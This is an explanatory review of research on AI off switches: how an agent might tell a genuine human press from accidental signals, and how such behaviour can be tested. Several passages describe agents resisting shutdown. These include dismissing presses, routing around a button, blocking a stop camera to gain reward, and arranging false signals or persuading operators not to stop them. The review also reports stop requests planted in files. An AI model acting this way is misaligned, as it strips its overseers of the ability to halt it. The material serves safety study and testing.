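| Diamond in a vault | whether the diamond is still there | shine, hardness, printed contents | tampering probe 0.93, dirtiness probe 0.91, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89; all beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | whether an AI in a story will meet its profit target | an auditor's three checks | tampering probe did best; some baselines ranked fake cases above real ones |
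| Text properties | whether a text meets a condition | three features of an edited version of the text | tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | whether a program is correct | test cases | no method clearly improved on the baselines |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the best results on the diamonds and the stories. They write in one place that no method came close to a classifier trained on the true labels, and in another that some methods almost matched it. On the other two datasets, they report that every method fell well short. They suspect this is partly because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in those datasets. For example, a program that fails one test may just contain an honest mistake.

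The diamond results held up when the programs used kinds of action absent from the training data, which is encouraging because new kinds of accident might press an off-switch button. But scores also changed little when Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords with random letters, so the detectors may have relied on patterns that had little to do with the model's understanding of code.

These methods don't work for a button with a single reading. Roger and colleagues argue that one yes-or-no measurement is not enough, because there is nothing to check it against, although a single camera may be enough if its video is detailed. With a camera on the button, designers could collect every case where the reading is 1 and no hand is visible, and train a tampering probe on them without labelling any. A rock that falls beside a glove would probably resemble those cases. But if a power surge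 always made both sensors falsely indicate a press, there would be no mismatches to train on, so the probe might miss it.

The tampering probe also has trouble when a failed accident coincides with a real press. Suppose a guard deflects a rock just as the operator pushes the button. The model represents a rock that could have caused a false reading, so the probe may flag her press. Roger and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their approach, which can't distinguish a measurement the AI has protected from one that somebody has successfully faked. Their datasets were also fixed in advance, so nothing in them was trying to evade detection, as an agent with an interest in its own button might.

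More recent work has not produced a reliable detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests detectors on models that researchers deliberately trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors compare a model's internal features in new cases with those in trusted ones. Across many combinations of features and scoring rules, some detectors separated normal from abnormal behaviour very well on some tasks. But the paper concludes that the technique, while it may be useful when little is at stake, isn't yet ready for high-stakes uses, which would include an off switch for a capable agent.

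### Would the press have happened anyway?

A person usually presses an off switch because of what it will do, while a falling rock would land on it whatever the switch did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

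They illustrate the test with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. This change shows that the mouse's choice is a decision.

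Kenton and colleagues don't apply their test to off switches, but the first workshop's figures show how it might work. Over 10,000 days, people press the button about ten times and something else sets it off about once. Suppose the designers disconnect the button from the agent's shutdown mechanism, keep a counter attached to it, and tell everyone. People would then have little reason to press it, so their ten presses might drop to one, while rocks would fall on it as often as before.

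The test works only if the designers announce that the button is disconnected. If they disconnected it secretly, the operator would press it as usual, and the test couldn't distinguish her presses from a falling rock. Running the experiment directly is also impractical, since 10,000 days is about 27 years. For a single press, the agent would instead have to use its world model to predict whether the press would still have happened if whoever caused it had known that the button did nothing. A slip of the hand would have happened anyway, so the test correctly groups it with the rock.

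Drills are harder to classify. An operator who runs a drill every Monday at noon might press the button even if she knew it was disconnected, because her aim is to complete the drill. If the agent tests only whether she would press a button that couldn't stop it, it will treat the drill like a falling rock and keep working. But she would probably skip the drill if her manager no longer required it, so her behaviour does respond to other consequences. The designers would have to include those consequences in the test, or the agent would fail drills meant to check its off switch.

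Habit complicates the test, because an operator who has practised for years may press the button as soon as an alarm sounds, even if someone told her that morning that it was disconnected. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat attached to a heater that now cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The operator's habit likewise passes the test if her training is included, because her instructors would not have taught her to press a dead button. A smoke alarm that presses the button automatically would also pass if its design process were included.

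Whether a child's press passes the test depends on what the child enjoys. A child who likes the click of the button will press it whether or not it is connected, so the test excludes that press. A child who likes to watch the robot freeze will lose interest once the button stops working, so her presses pass. She presses the button to stop the agent, just as an operator does, and the test cannot account for who is allowed to do so.

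The test does distinguish the rock from the agent's own robot arm, although the two had identical rows in the table of cases. An agent that presses its button for some purpose would stop if pressing no longer served that purpose, so its press counts as a decision. The designers then need to know whose decision it was. Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm that groups decisions by the goals they serve, but it fails when two agents share a goal. In one of their examples, a human and a robot have the same utility function, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. It could make the same mistake with an agent built to share its operator's goals.

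Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms identify decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available option, which people in an emergency don't always do. Another is that an experimenter can change how each variable depends on its causes. The results also depend on which variables the model contains. If a model includes the agent's shutdown but not the damage the operator wants to prevent, shutdown will look like her ultimate goal. If it includes the button's position but not her decision, the algorithm may label the position as the decision.

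## Deciding when to stop while in doubt

An agent that tries to tell presses from rocks will rarely be certain, so its designers have to decide how sure it must be before it ignores a reading of 1. Let F be the cost of a false stop, M the cost of a missed stop, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the press event has occurred. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

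stopping: (1 − p)F
carrying on: pM

Stopping is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed stop is 10,000 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. In the first workshop, a reading of 1 gives odds of 10 to 1 that a person pressed the button. The agent should ignore the reading only if further evidence brings those odds below 1 to 10,000. That evidence would have to be more than 100,000 times as likely if a rock fell on the button as if a person pressed it.

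The workshop camera falls far short of this, since a report of no hand favours a rock by only about 20 to 1. Four cameras would be enough if their errors were independent and none of them reported a hand. But suppose the operator uses a broom handle in one genuine press in 1,000, and no camera recognises it as a hand. Then the evidence can never favour a rock by more than 1,000 to 1, however many cameras the designers install, so the agent should stop every time.

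The possible savings are also small. Over 10,000 days, the first workshop has about ten genuine presses and one spurious one. Taking F as 1, an agent that stops on every press loses 1, so perfect judgement could save only 1. An agent that ignored one genuine press in 100,000 would lose as much. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate was below this, the designers would need to see it respond correctly to about 300,000 genuine presses in a row.

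Holtman's rule of stopping on every press is therefore right when false stops are rare and do little harm. Very frequent false stops can make it wrong. If rocks hit the button every hour and a person presses it once a year, the probability that a person caused any given signal of 1 is about 0.00011, which is still just above the threshold for stopping. A single camera showing no hand on the button would then be enough to justify carrying on. A better solution would be to shield the button from rocks with a roof.

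The case for stopping when in doubt is weaker if a false stop is dangerous. If a false stop is as bad as ignoring a real press, the agent should stop only when the probability that a person pressed the button is above 0.5. In the first workshop, that probability is 0.34 when the reading is 1 and the camera shows no hand, so the agent should keep working.

### False stops that do harm

Something close to Turner's falling rock happened at an open-pit mine in Western Australia in April 2018. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 261*, a face shovel (a large digging machine) lost power while loading a truck at night. The pit face had collapsed, and the loose material appears to have pulled the wire of the shovel's emergency shutdown switch. The operator went to investigate and died when a hydraulic access ladder swung down. The ladder's switch, which had its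 own power supply, was next to the shutdown switch, and neither had a label.

The stop itself may have been good, since the pit face was coming down. An agent that correctly identified the cause as falling rock and kept digging might have made matters worse. The accident also shows that the harm from a false stop includes the effects of what people do next, so designers who counted only the lost digging time would set F too low.

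IMCA's *Accidental activation of emergency stop during saturation diving operations* (2019), a safety notice from an offshore contractors' association, describes how engine room crew in a narrow passageway accidentally knocked the uncovered emergency stop buttons for two oil pumps while their ship had divers in the water. One of the ship's propulsion systems shut down. The ship held its position and the divers got back safely, but the system took almost an hour to restart.

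The same press in harbour would only have been a nuisance, so F can change from hour to hour. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to specified circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different ones. Designers could use such a definition to list in advance when an immediate stop is dangerous. The agent would then need to recognise that divers are in the water, which is probably easier than working out why someone pressed a button.

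### Emergency stops on machines

The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode, except protective ones such as releasing trapped people. It must stay in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. A machine that ignored presses it judged accidental would conflict with the override requirement.

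The standard also requires a design that lets a person decide to press the button without considering what the stop will do. The designers have to consider that beforehand. They can have the button cut the power immediately, or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. In the terms used above, they are supposed to make F small before anyone needs the button.

The standard addresses the cause of a press only after the machine has stopped. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide, quotes a clause requiring the machine's instructions to tell people to inspect the machine and find the reason for the press before they release the button. People therefore judge the cause while the machine can do no further damage.

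Designers must also prevent accidental presses, preferably by putting the button out of the way. They should use a protective shroud only if other measures aren't feasible, and it must not hinder a deliberate press. A shroud can even cause an accidental press. IMCA's *Accidental shutdown of main engines* (2008) describes a crew member who was thrown against a plastic cover when the ship rolled. The cover was so flexible that it bent and pressed the buttons underneath, and the ship lost its main engines for 35 minutes.

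Many industrial safety systems also shut down a process when a sensor detects something wrong, without waiting for a person. Engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip, and a failure to shut down when needed a failure on demand. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that most of these systems shut the process down when certain parts fail or the power goes off, which makes spurious trips more likely. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for these systems, even classes a failure that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure". The divers' case suggests that this label can mislead. Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020) notes that the process industry's standard requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate, but that safety engineers are often preoccupied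 with failure on demand and unfamiliar with the idea.

Voting among sensors can reduce both kinds of failure. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real demands and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, independently of the others. The last column below assumes ten real demands in 10,000 days, with F = 1 and M = 10,000.

| Rule for stopping | Chance of missing a demand | False stops in 10,000 days | Expected cost over 10,000 days |
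|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Either of two sensors | 0.0001 | 20 | 30 |
| Both of two sensors | 0.0199 | 0.01 | 1,990 |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 30 |

Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false stops but gives the worst overall result, because it doubles missed stops. With these weights on the two kinds of error, adding a third sensor barely improves on stopping when either of two responds. A third sensor would help much more if false stops were dangerous.

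Voting among sensors works only when they fail independently. If one of three electrical contacts under a button were faulty, the other two would outvote it, but a rock would close all three. Requiring someone to press two of three separate buttons would exclude most rocks, but a person could no longer stop the machine with one action.

Handbooks such as SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (2021) give designers failure rates for components. How often a rock or an elbow hits a particular button depends on where the button is, so designers have to count those presses on site.

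### A press as evidence about the plan

Under the threshold rule, a press is a command, and the agent judges only whether someone gave it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a press as evidence about what the human wants. In the game, a robot has a plan worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the off switch. The robot aims only to maximize the human's payoff.

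A rational human presses exactly when U is negative. The robot then never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5. Waiting is worth 9, because the human would block the plan if it were harmful, so Δ is 9 − 5 = 4.

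Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted their model to distinguish a human's press from random lightning. If presses had nothing to do with U, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options. Their proof needs the robot to know that any press comes from the human. If a rock might hit the switch while the robot waits, a press is weaker evidence that the plan is harmful:

| Robot's initial probability that the plan is harmful | Chance of a rock | Probability of harm after a press | Expected value of the plan after a press | Better choice |
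|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −40 | stop |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | −16.3 | stop |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.9 | carry on |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.5 | carry on |

The robot should stop if the probability that the plan is harmful is above 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. This is the earlier threshold with F = 10 and M = 40, but p is now the probability of harm, and the robot derives F and M from its own estimates of what the human wants.

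In the last row, rocks are no more common than in the second, but the robot is more confident in its plan. Since the human would press only to stop a harmful plan, and the robot thinks the plan is almost certainly good, it concludes that a rock probably hit the switch. This is worrying because, even though the robot reasons correctly from its beliefs, it will dismiss the press meant to correct them if they are wrong.

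Human error also weakens the evidence. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε whether the plan is good or bad, waiting in the original example is worth 9 − 13ε. Waiting then beats acting at once only if ε is below about 0.31. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. In their view, a responsible design would not give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

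They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of the human allowing the plan rises as the plan's value U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if presses were random, like lightning. The robot should wait only if its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness outweigh that loss. If rocks often fall on the button, presses depend less on U, so the robot has less incentive to wait.

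Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge isn't very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

Some later versions of the game change how the human decides but still assume that a human sends the signal. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human acts on a noisy version of her preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), she sends a shutdown command together with her preferences. Neither model includes a button press caused by something other than a human, such as a falling rock. *The Veto Variable*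 (2026) observes that treating the human as an informative signal is an engineering commitment, because nobody can infer both a person's goals and her rationality from her behaviour without further assumptions. Designers also have to supply the assumption that a person sent the signal.

### When the agent's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey objected that an agent may disregard even a press that it recognises as human. In one of his games, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

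The faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it ignores an instruction to shut down, which only gives it information about θ. In 5% of cases the fault is present and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The human can now tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a correct agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears in another version, where the faulty agent can take a route on which the button doesn't work. The agent takes that route because it expects the human might press the button.

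Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down. A reward of 100 makes even a correct agent shut down when it should be working. A simple form of indifference, which gives the agent the reward it would have expected from that point on, works if avoiding the button lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 but fails if avoiding it raises the reward by 0.01. Holtman's agent had the same weakness, despite its more refined balancing term.

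In another of Carey's examples, an agent watches a human repeatedly choose between a good action and a bad one, but its model treats them as the same action. The agent predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes a check meant to detect a faulty model, and then takes the bad action every time. An agent that grouped broom-handle presses with falling objects could pass a similar check on its own records, because it would see nothing wrong in them.

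The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* applies only if the robot's prior beliefs and its account of the human's preferences are right. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when something in the agent has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't depend on nearly everything else being right. He recommends a small module, with code simple enough to verify, that checks for shutdown commands and overrides the agent. The agent should have no reason to damage the module and some small reason to keep it. He thinks designers could probably describe such a system within the same framework.

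### When the agent knows more than the operator

The strongest argument for letting the agent judge is that it may know something the operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original off-switch game so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They still have the same payoffs, and the human is still perfectly rational.

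In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a program written for one of the two versions, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

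If the AI always asks, the human should say no on version 1.0, where the possible crash outweighs the gain, and yes on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the program for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the program for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. So an AI that shares the human's goals exactly bypasses her off switch half the time.

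Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to the human without loss if the human's observations include everything useful in the AI's. If the AI's observations instead include everything useful in the human's, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer less often.

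If either the agent or the human can tell the other everything they have observed, the one who receives the information can make the decision alone. This suggests that an agent that suspects a rock hit the button could still stop, report its suspicion, and let the human decide whether to restart it. The model assumes that asking the human has no drawbacks, which isn't true if each false stop lasts until someone answers.

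### Who decides that it was a rock

An agent's judgement is likely to be worst when people most need the switch. Suppose the agent recognises rocks perfectly, but in 1 genuine press in 1,000, a fault in its model makes it mistake the operator for a rock. Over 10,000 days in the first workshop, its expected loss from missed stops is 10 × 0.001 × M, or 0.01M. An agent that stops on every press loses F over the same period. Letting the agent judge therefore loses 100 times as much as always stopping if M is 10,000 times F, but only a hundredth as much if M equals F. The two policies are equally good when a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false one.

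That calculation assumes that any mistake the agent makes is honest. But an agent that expects to achieve more by carrying on gains from classing a press as a rock. It might arrange for rocks to fall often, so that a reading of 1 becomes weak evidence of a press, or avoid looking at the button. An agent designed to stop on every reading of 1 gains nothing by classing a press as a rock, but the design still needs something like Holtman's balancing term to keep the agent from interfering with the button.

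Where a false stop could kill someone, these worries don't justify an immediate halt on every press. A self-driving car that cut its power on a motorway because a suitcase slid onto the button would endanger its passengers and everyone behind it. Designers can often avoid the dilemma by changing what the stop does. If a press makes the car pull over and park, F is much smaller, and the car can respond the same way whether a passenger, a toddler or a suitcase pressed the button.

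Some machines have no response that is both quick and safe, so someone or something has to judge whether the button was really pressed. This could be a separate device with its own sensors, built and tested like Carey's small module. It would block the signal only in a few cases specified by its designers, such as when a heavy object is on the button and nobody is in the room. The device would make mistakes and would need protection from the agent, but it would have no plan of its own for a press to interrupt.

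## Testing whether the agent responds to the event

An agent can follow the wrong variable for years without anyone noticing if presses and readings of 1 nearly always occur together. Testers have to separate them on purpose. They can cross the press event (absent or present) with the reading (0 or 1), which gives four kinds of trial:

- **Press, reading 1:** an operator presses a working button.
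- **No press, reading 0:** nothing touches the button.
- **No press, reading 1:** a tester drops a rock on the button.
- **Press, reading 0:** an operator presses the button after a tester has disconnected the wire.

Suppose an agent's rule for stopping depends only on these two variables and gives the right answer when they match. The rule can still go either way in each of the two mismatched cases, so there are four possible rules:

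| The agent stops if | Press, reading 1 | No press, reading 0 | No press, reading 1 | Press, reading 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reading is 1 | stops | works | stops | works |
| the press event occurs | stops | works | works | stops |
| either is true | stops | works | stops | stops |
| both are true | stops | works | works | works |

All four rows are the same in the two matched cases, so any number of ordinary presses would not distinguish these agents. Each row has a different pattern in the mismatched cases.

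The first row is Holtman's rule, under which the agent stops on every reading of 1. Stopping for the rock is the correct response for this agent, so testers should write down the correct response for each design before they begin. If the wire is disconnected, the agent carries on because it receives no reading of 1, which is a fault in the hardware rather than in its reasoning. In Holtman's version with signed messages, disconnecting the wire would count as a press, so testers would have to jam the button while the messages kept arriving.

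An agent that tries to infer the press event but stops when in doubt may produce the results in the third row, because it will often stop for the rock too. Testers then can't tell it from Holtman's agent with the rock trial, but they can with the disconnected wire. If the agent calculates a probability of a press, testers can also check whether that probability decreases when they drop the rock. A separate device that can block the signal but can't create one belongs in the fourth row.

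The trial with the disconnected wire is informative only if the press leaves some other trace, such as a camera image. An agent that receives only the reading can't stop in that trial, whatever its utility term refers to. The rock trial tests only for rocks, so testers need another mismatched trial for each additional cause they want to exclude, such as a child, a slip, or a rock combined with a replayed video of a hand.

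The matched trials are still necessary as controls, because an agent that never stops passes the rock trial, and one that has already crashed passes the trial with the disconnected wire.

### How many trials

Testers need only a few mismatched trials to identify which rule the agent follows. Suppose an agent that follows the press event stops in at most 10% of rock trials, and one that follows the reading stops in at least 90%. If testers run ten rock trials and judge by what the agent does in most of them, they will fail to identify its rule less than 0.2% of the time.

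Rare missed stops are much harder to rule out. If an agent misses a fraction p of genuine presses, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. After a perfect run, testers can reject with 95% confidence any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the agent misses none of n presses, its miss rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. Tolerating one miss raises this to about 47,000 trials, and tolerating two raises it to about 63,000. Testers have to choose one of these plans in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the bound. Even an agent with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000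 has a 26% chance of missing at least one press in 30,000 and so failing the zero-miss test.

Testers have to stage these presses. In the first workshop, where people press the button on 1 day in 1,000, it would take about 82,000 years to collect 30,000 natural presses, but staging them at one a minute would take 500 hours. The bound on false stops can usually be much looser, and 300 rock trials without a stop would bound that rate at 1%.

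The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If operators use a broom handle for 1 press in 1,000 and the tests include no broom handles, the agent could pass all 30,000 trials and still miss every one of those presses in use. If the tests include broom handles at their natural rate, about 30 trials will use one. A perfect result on those 30 bounds the miss rate for broom handles at only about 10%, so testers worried about emergencies should include unusual presses at a much higher rate than they expect in use.

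The trials must also be independent. A thousand presses by one operator in one room may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If the designers change the agent after a miss, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

### A camera the agent can block

Testers create the mismatch in the trials above, but an agent can also create one itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed this in *MONA* (2025) with Camera Dropbox, a simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera aimed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The run ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the camera works as a stop signal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step.

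If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the run doesn't end when a box enters the hole, so the agent can collect the reward for both boxes. The second box adds 1 to the reward, so blocking the camera raises the agent's total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that needed 30 extra steps would score 0.70 more than one that did what the designers wanted, so anyone who compared the two by observed reward alone would prefer the wrong one.

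Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it considers. They also gave it approval for each action, calculated from a policy that does the task as intended. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step left the camera alone and pushed in one box. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, at some horizons it did the task well without blocking the camera.

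The short-sighted agent's success doesn't show that it can tell a box in the hole from a camera image of one. It had no reason to block the camera because the benefit came too late to affect its choice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent an agent from benefiting from a single bad action. Off-switch testers should therefore make their trials long enough for the agent to benefit from tampering, and they should judge the result from the event itself. A pass by an agent that plans one step ahead is also poor evidence that an agent planning fifty steps ahead would pass.

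Another experiment in the paper used deliberate mismatches to find out what information a language model was basing its decisions on. The model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. In the data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time.

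After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than should have been possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the correct decision the same. The model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. A model trained with the short horizon showed no such fall. Neither the ordinary scores nor the monitor had revealed the problem, just as a record of matched presses would not reveal that an agent follows the wrong variable. Placing the coins randomly in CoinRun tested agents in the same way.

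### Sensors that tell a hand from an object

An agent's sensors partly determine whether it can pass the mismatched trials. Robotics researchers study a similar problem because a robot arm that works beside people has to respond differently to a guiding hand than to an accidental collision. *A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation* notes that the robot can't immediately tell whether a person touched it on purpose.

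Robots usually respond to contact in the opposite way to what an off switch needs. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes robots that halt after an accidental collision and yield to intentional contact. An agent with an off switch should stop for a deliberate press and, if the designers want it to make the distinction, carry on after an accidental one. The more dangerous error for a robot arm is to mistake a collision for a guiding hand, while for an off switch it is to mistake a deliberate press for an accident. A classifier adjusted to avoid mistaking collisions for intentional contact may therefore mistake more deliberate presses for accidents.

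The closest experiment to Turner's rock is probably *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025), which used only a robot arm's built-in sensors to tell contact with a person from contact with aluminium or PVC. The classifier was right in 91.11% of test cases and also ran in real time on a physical arm. The overall figure doesn't show how often it mistook people for objects, which would cause missed stops, or objects for people. The researchers chose people and aluminium to represent soft and hard contact, with PVC in between, so a soft bag falling on a button might look like a person.

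In *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot arm could recognise a tap, a push and a grab. The person touching the arm wore a glove with pressure sensors, which separately recorded when contact occurred. Off-switch testers need a similar record that doesn't depend on the agent's own sensors. The table compares two of the study's models, one that received the joint signals broken down by frequency and one that received the raw signals.

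| Input to the model | Arm position | Missed contacts | False alarms | Gestures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | in the training data | 3.01% | 3.65% | 95.72% |
| Frequencies | new | 2.04% | 4.57% | 95.76% |
| Raw signals | in the training data | 4.36% | 2.22% | 92.36% |
| Raw signals | new | 1.96% | 6.94% | 71.17% |

In the new position, the model with raw signals still detected most contacts but often misidentified the gesture. Testers who measured only contact detection would have overlooked most of this decline. The frequency model did much better, but it still missed 3.85% of single taps in the new position, nearly 400 times the target of 1 in 10,000. Song and colleagues tested only deliberate touches by people, so their results don't show how the models would respond to a falling rock.

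New people can be as difficult for a classifier as new positions. *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025) tested classifiers on five kinds of touch from five people. The best was over 90% accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 between people. A neural network averaged over 75% but varied much more. Five people are too few to say much about everyone else, because a classifier that worked perfectly for all five could still fail for up to 45% of the population, at 95% confidence.

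A stronger force sensor wouldn't solve the problem either. In the *LiHRA* data set (2025), intended contact, picking up a box and dangerous collisions all produced peaks in the force on a robot. Some collisions produced only small peaks, because the robot absorbed part of the impact or stopped before the force became high. The paper concludes that a safety monitor also needs to consider the context of a contact.

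Some data sets label accidents separately. *Human-Robot Physical Contact Classification Dataset* (Kang, 2023) provides 2,375 recordings from a robot arm, each labelled as no contact, intentional contact or collision. Even if a classifier got every recording right without having been trained on any of them, the bound on its overall error rate would be about 0.13%. The label "intentional contact" also means only that a person meant to touch the robot, not that they wanted to stop it.

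### Stop requests to language models

For an agent based on a language model, the signal may be a text message telling it to stop. The press event is then an authorised operator sending that message. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by inserting stop requests into recordings of software tasks. The requests carried a digital signature, which the model could ask to have checked before deciding what to do.

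The requests in these main tests were all genuine, so a model that stopped for any message, whoever wrote it, would have scored perfectly. The tests therefore can't show whether a model was responding to the operator or just to the words.

A smaller experiment tested this directly, without the signature check. The researchers put stop requests in files and other data that the model read during its work. No operator had sent these requests, so the model should have carried on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials, GPT-5.6-Sol in 12 and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Some models also failed to comply with genuine requests, and those that complied most reliably tended to stop most often for planted ones. A low rate of false stops is hard to interpret without the rate of missed stops, since a model that ignored every request would never make a false stop. Neither experiment included the equivalent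 of a disconnected wire, where an operator tries to stop the agent but the message doesn't arrive.

The main experiment called for 63,000 responses, but they were not independent. Each model gave about 3,000 responses on each of three data sets, and each set of 3,000 came from only 50 tasks or recorded sessions. On one data set, none of Grok 4.6's responses counted as non-compliant. If all 3,000 were independent, the upper bound on its non-compliance rate would be about 0.1%. If responses to the same task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 50 independent results, and the bound would be about 6%. Biyani and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, and warn that an interval of zero to zero doesn't show that the risk is zero.

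A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For recordings of real developers' work, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the stop request to 0.79 after it. For standard benchmark tasks, it was already above 0.9 before the request. Real recordings therefore make less obvious tests, though the stop request made them much easier to recognise. The models under test may also judge the transcripts differently from the two models that gave these estimates.

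Unclear instructions can also distort the result. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that resistance in one shutdown test disappeared when the instructions gave stopping priority over the task. Testers should state that priority explicitly, or they may mistake a conflict between instructions for a failure to recognise the signal.

A correct reply doesn't prove that anything has stopped. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' task commands and recorded the models' responses, but didn't check that a running process had ended. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. Whether the system halts depends on the model, that program and the program's permissions, so an off-switch test should include all three. The test should also give the agent a chance to interfere before the signal arrives.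 Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request would look fully compliant in their tests.

### Testing and then keeping the environment unchanged

Holtman argued that designers can make even an opaque learned model highly reliable by testing it under the conditions it will meet and then making sure those conditions never change. Turner replied that this would not work for a very capable agent, because people might not survive the tests and he didn't see how anyone could keep the world from changing.

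Holtman answered with the example of an agent that runs a paperclip factory. Its designers don't need to freeze the whole world. They need to keep the agent inside the factory, and keep intruders and radically new technologies out. He suggested several measures to use together:

- physical barriers that the agent can't break through with the resources it has
- human supervisors with an off switch who are not afraid to use it
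- an agent design that makes it less likely to want to leave
- automatic safety devices

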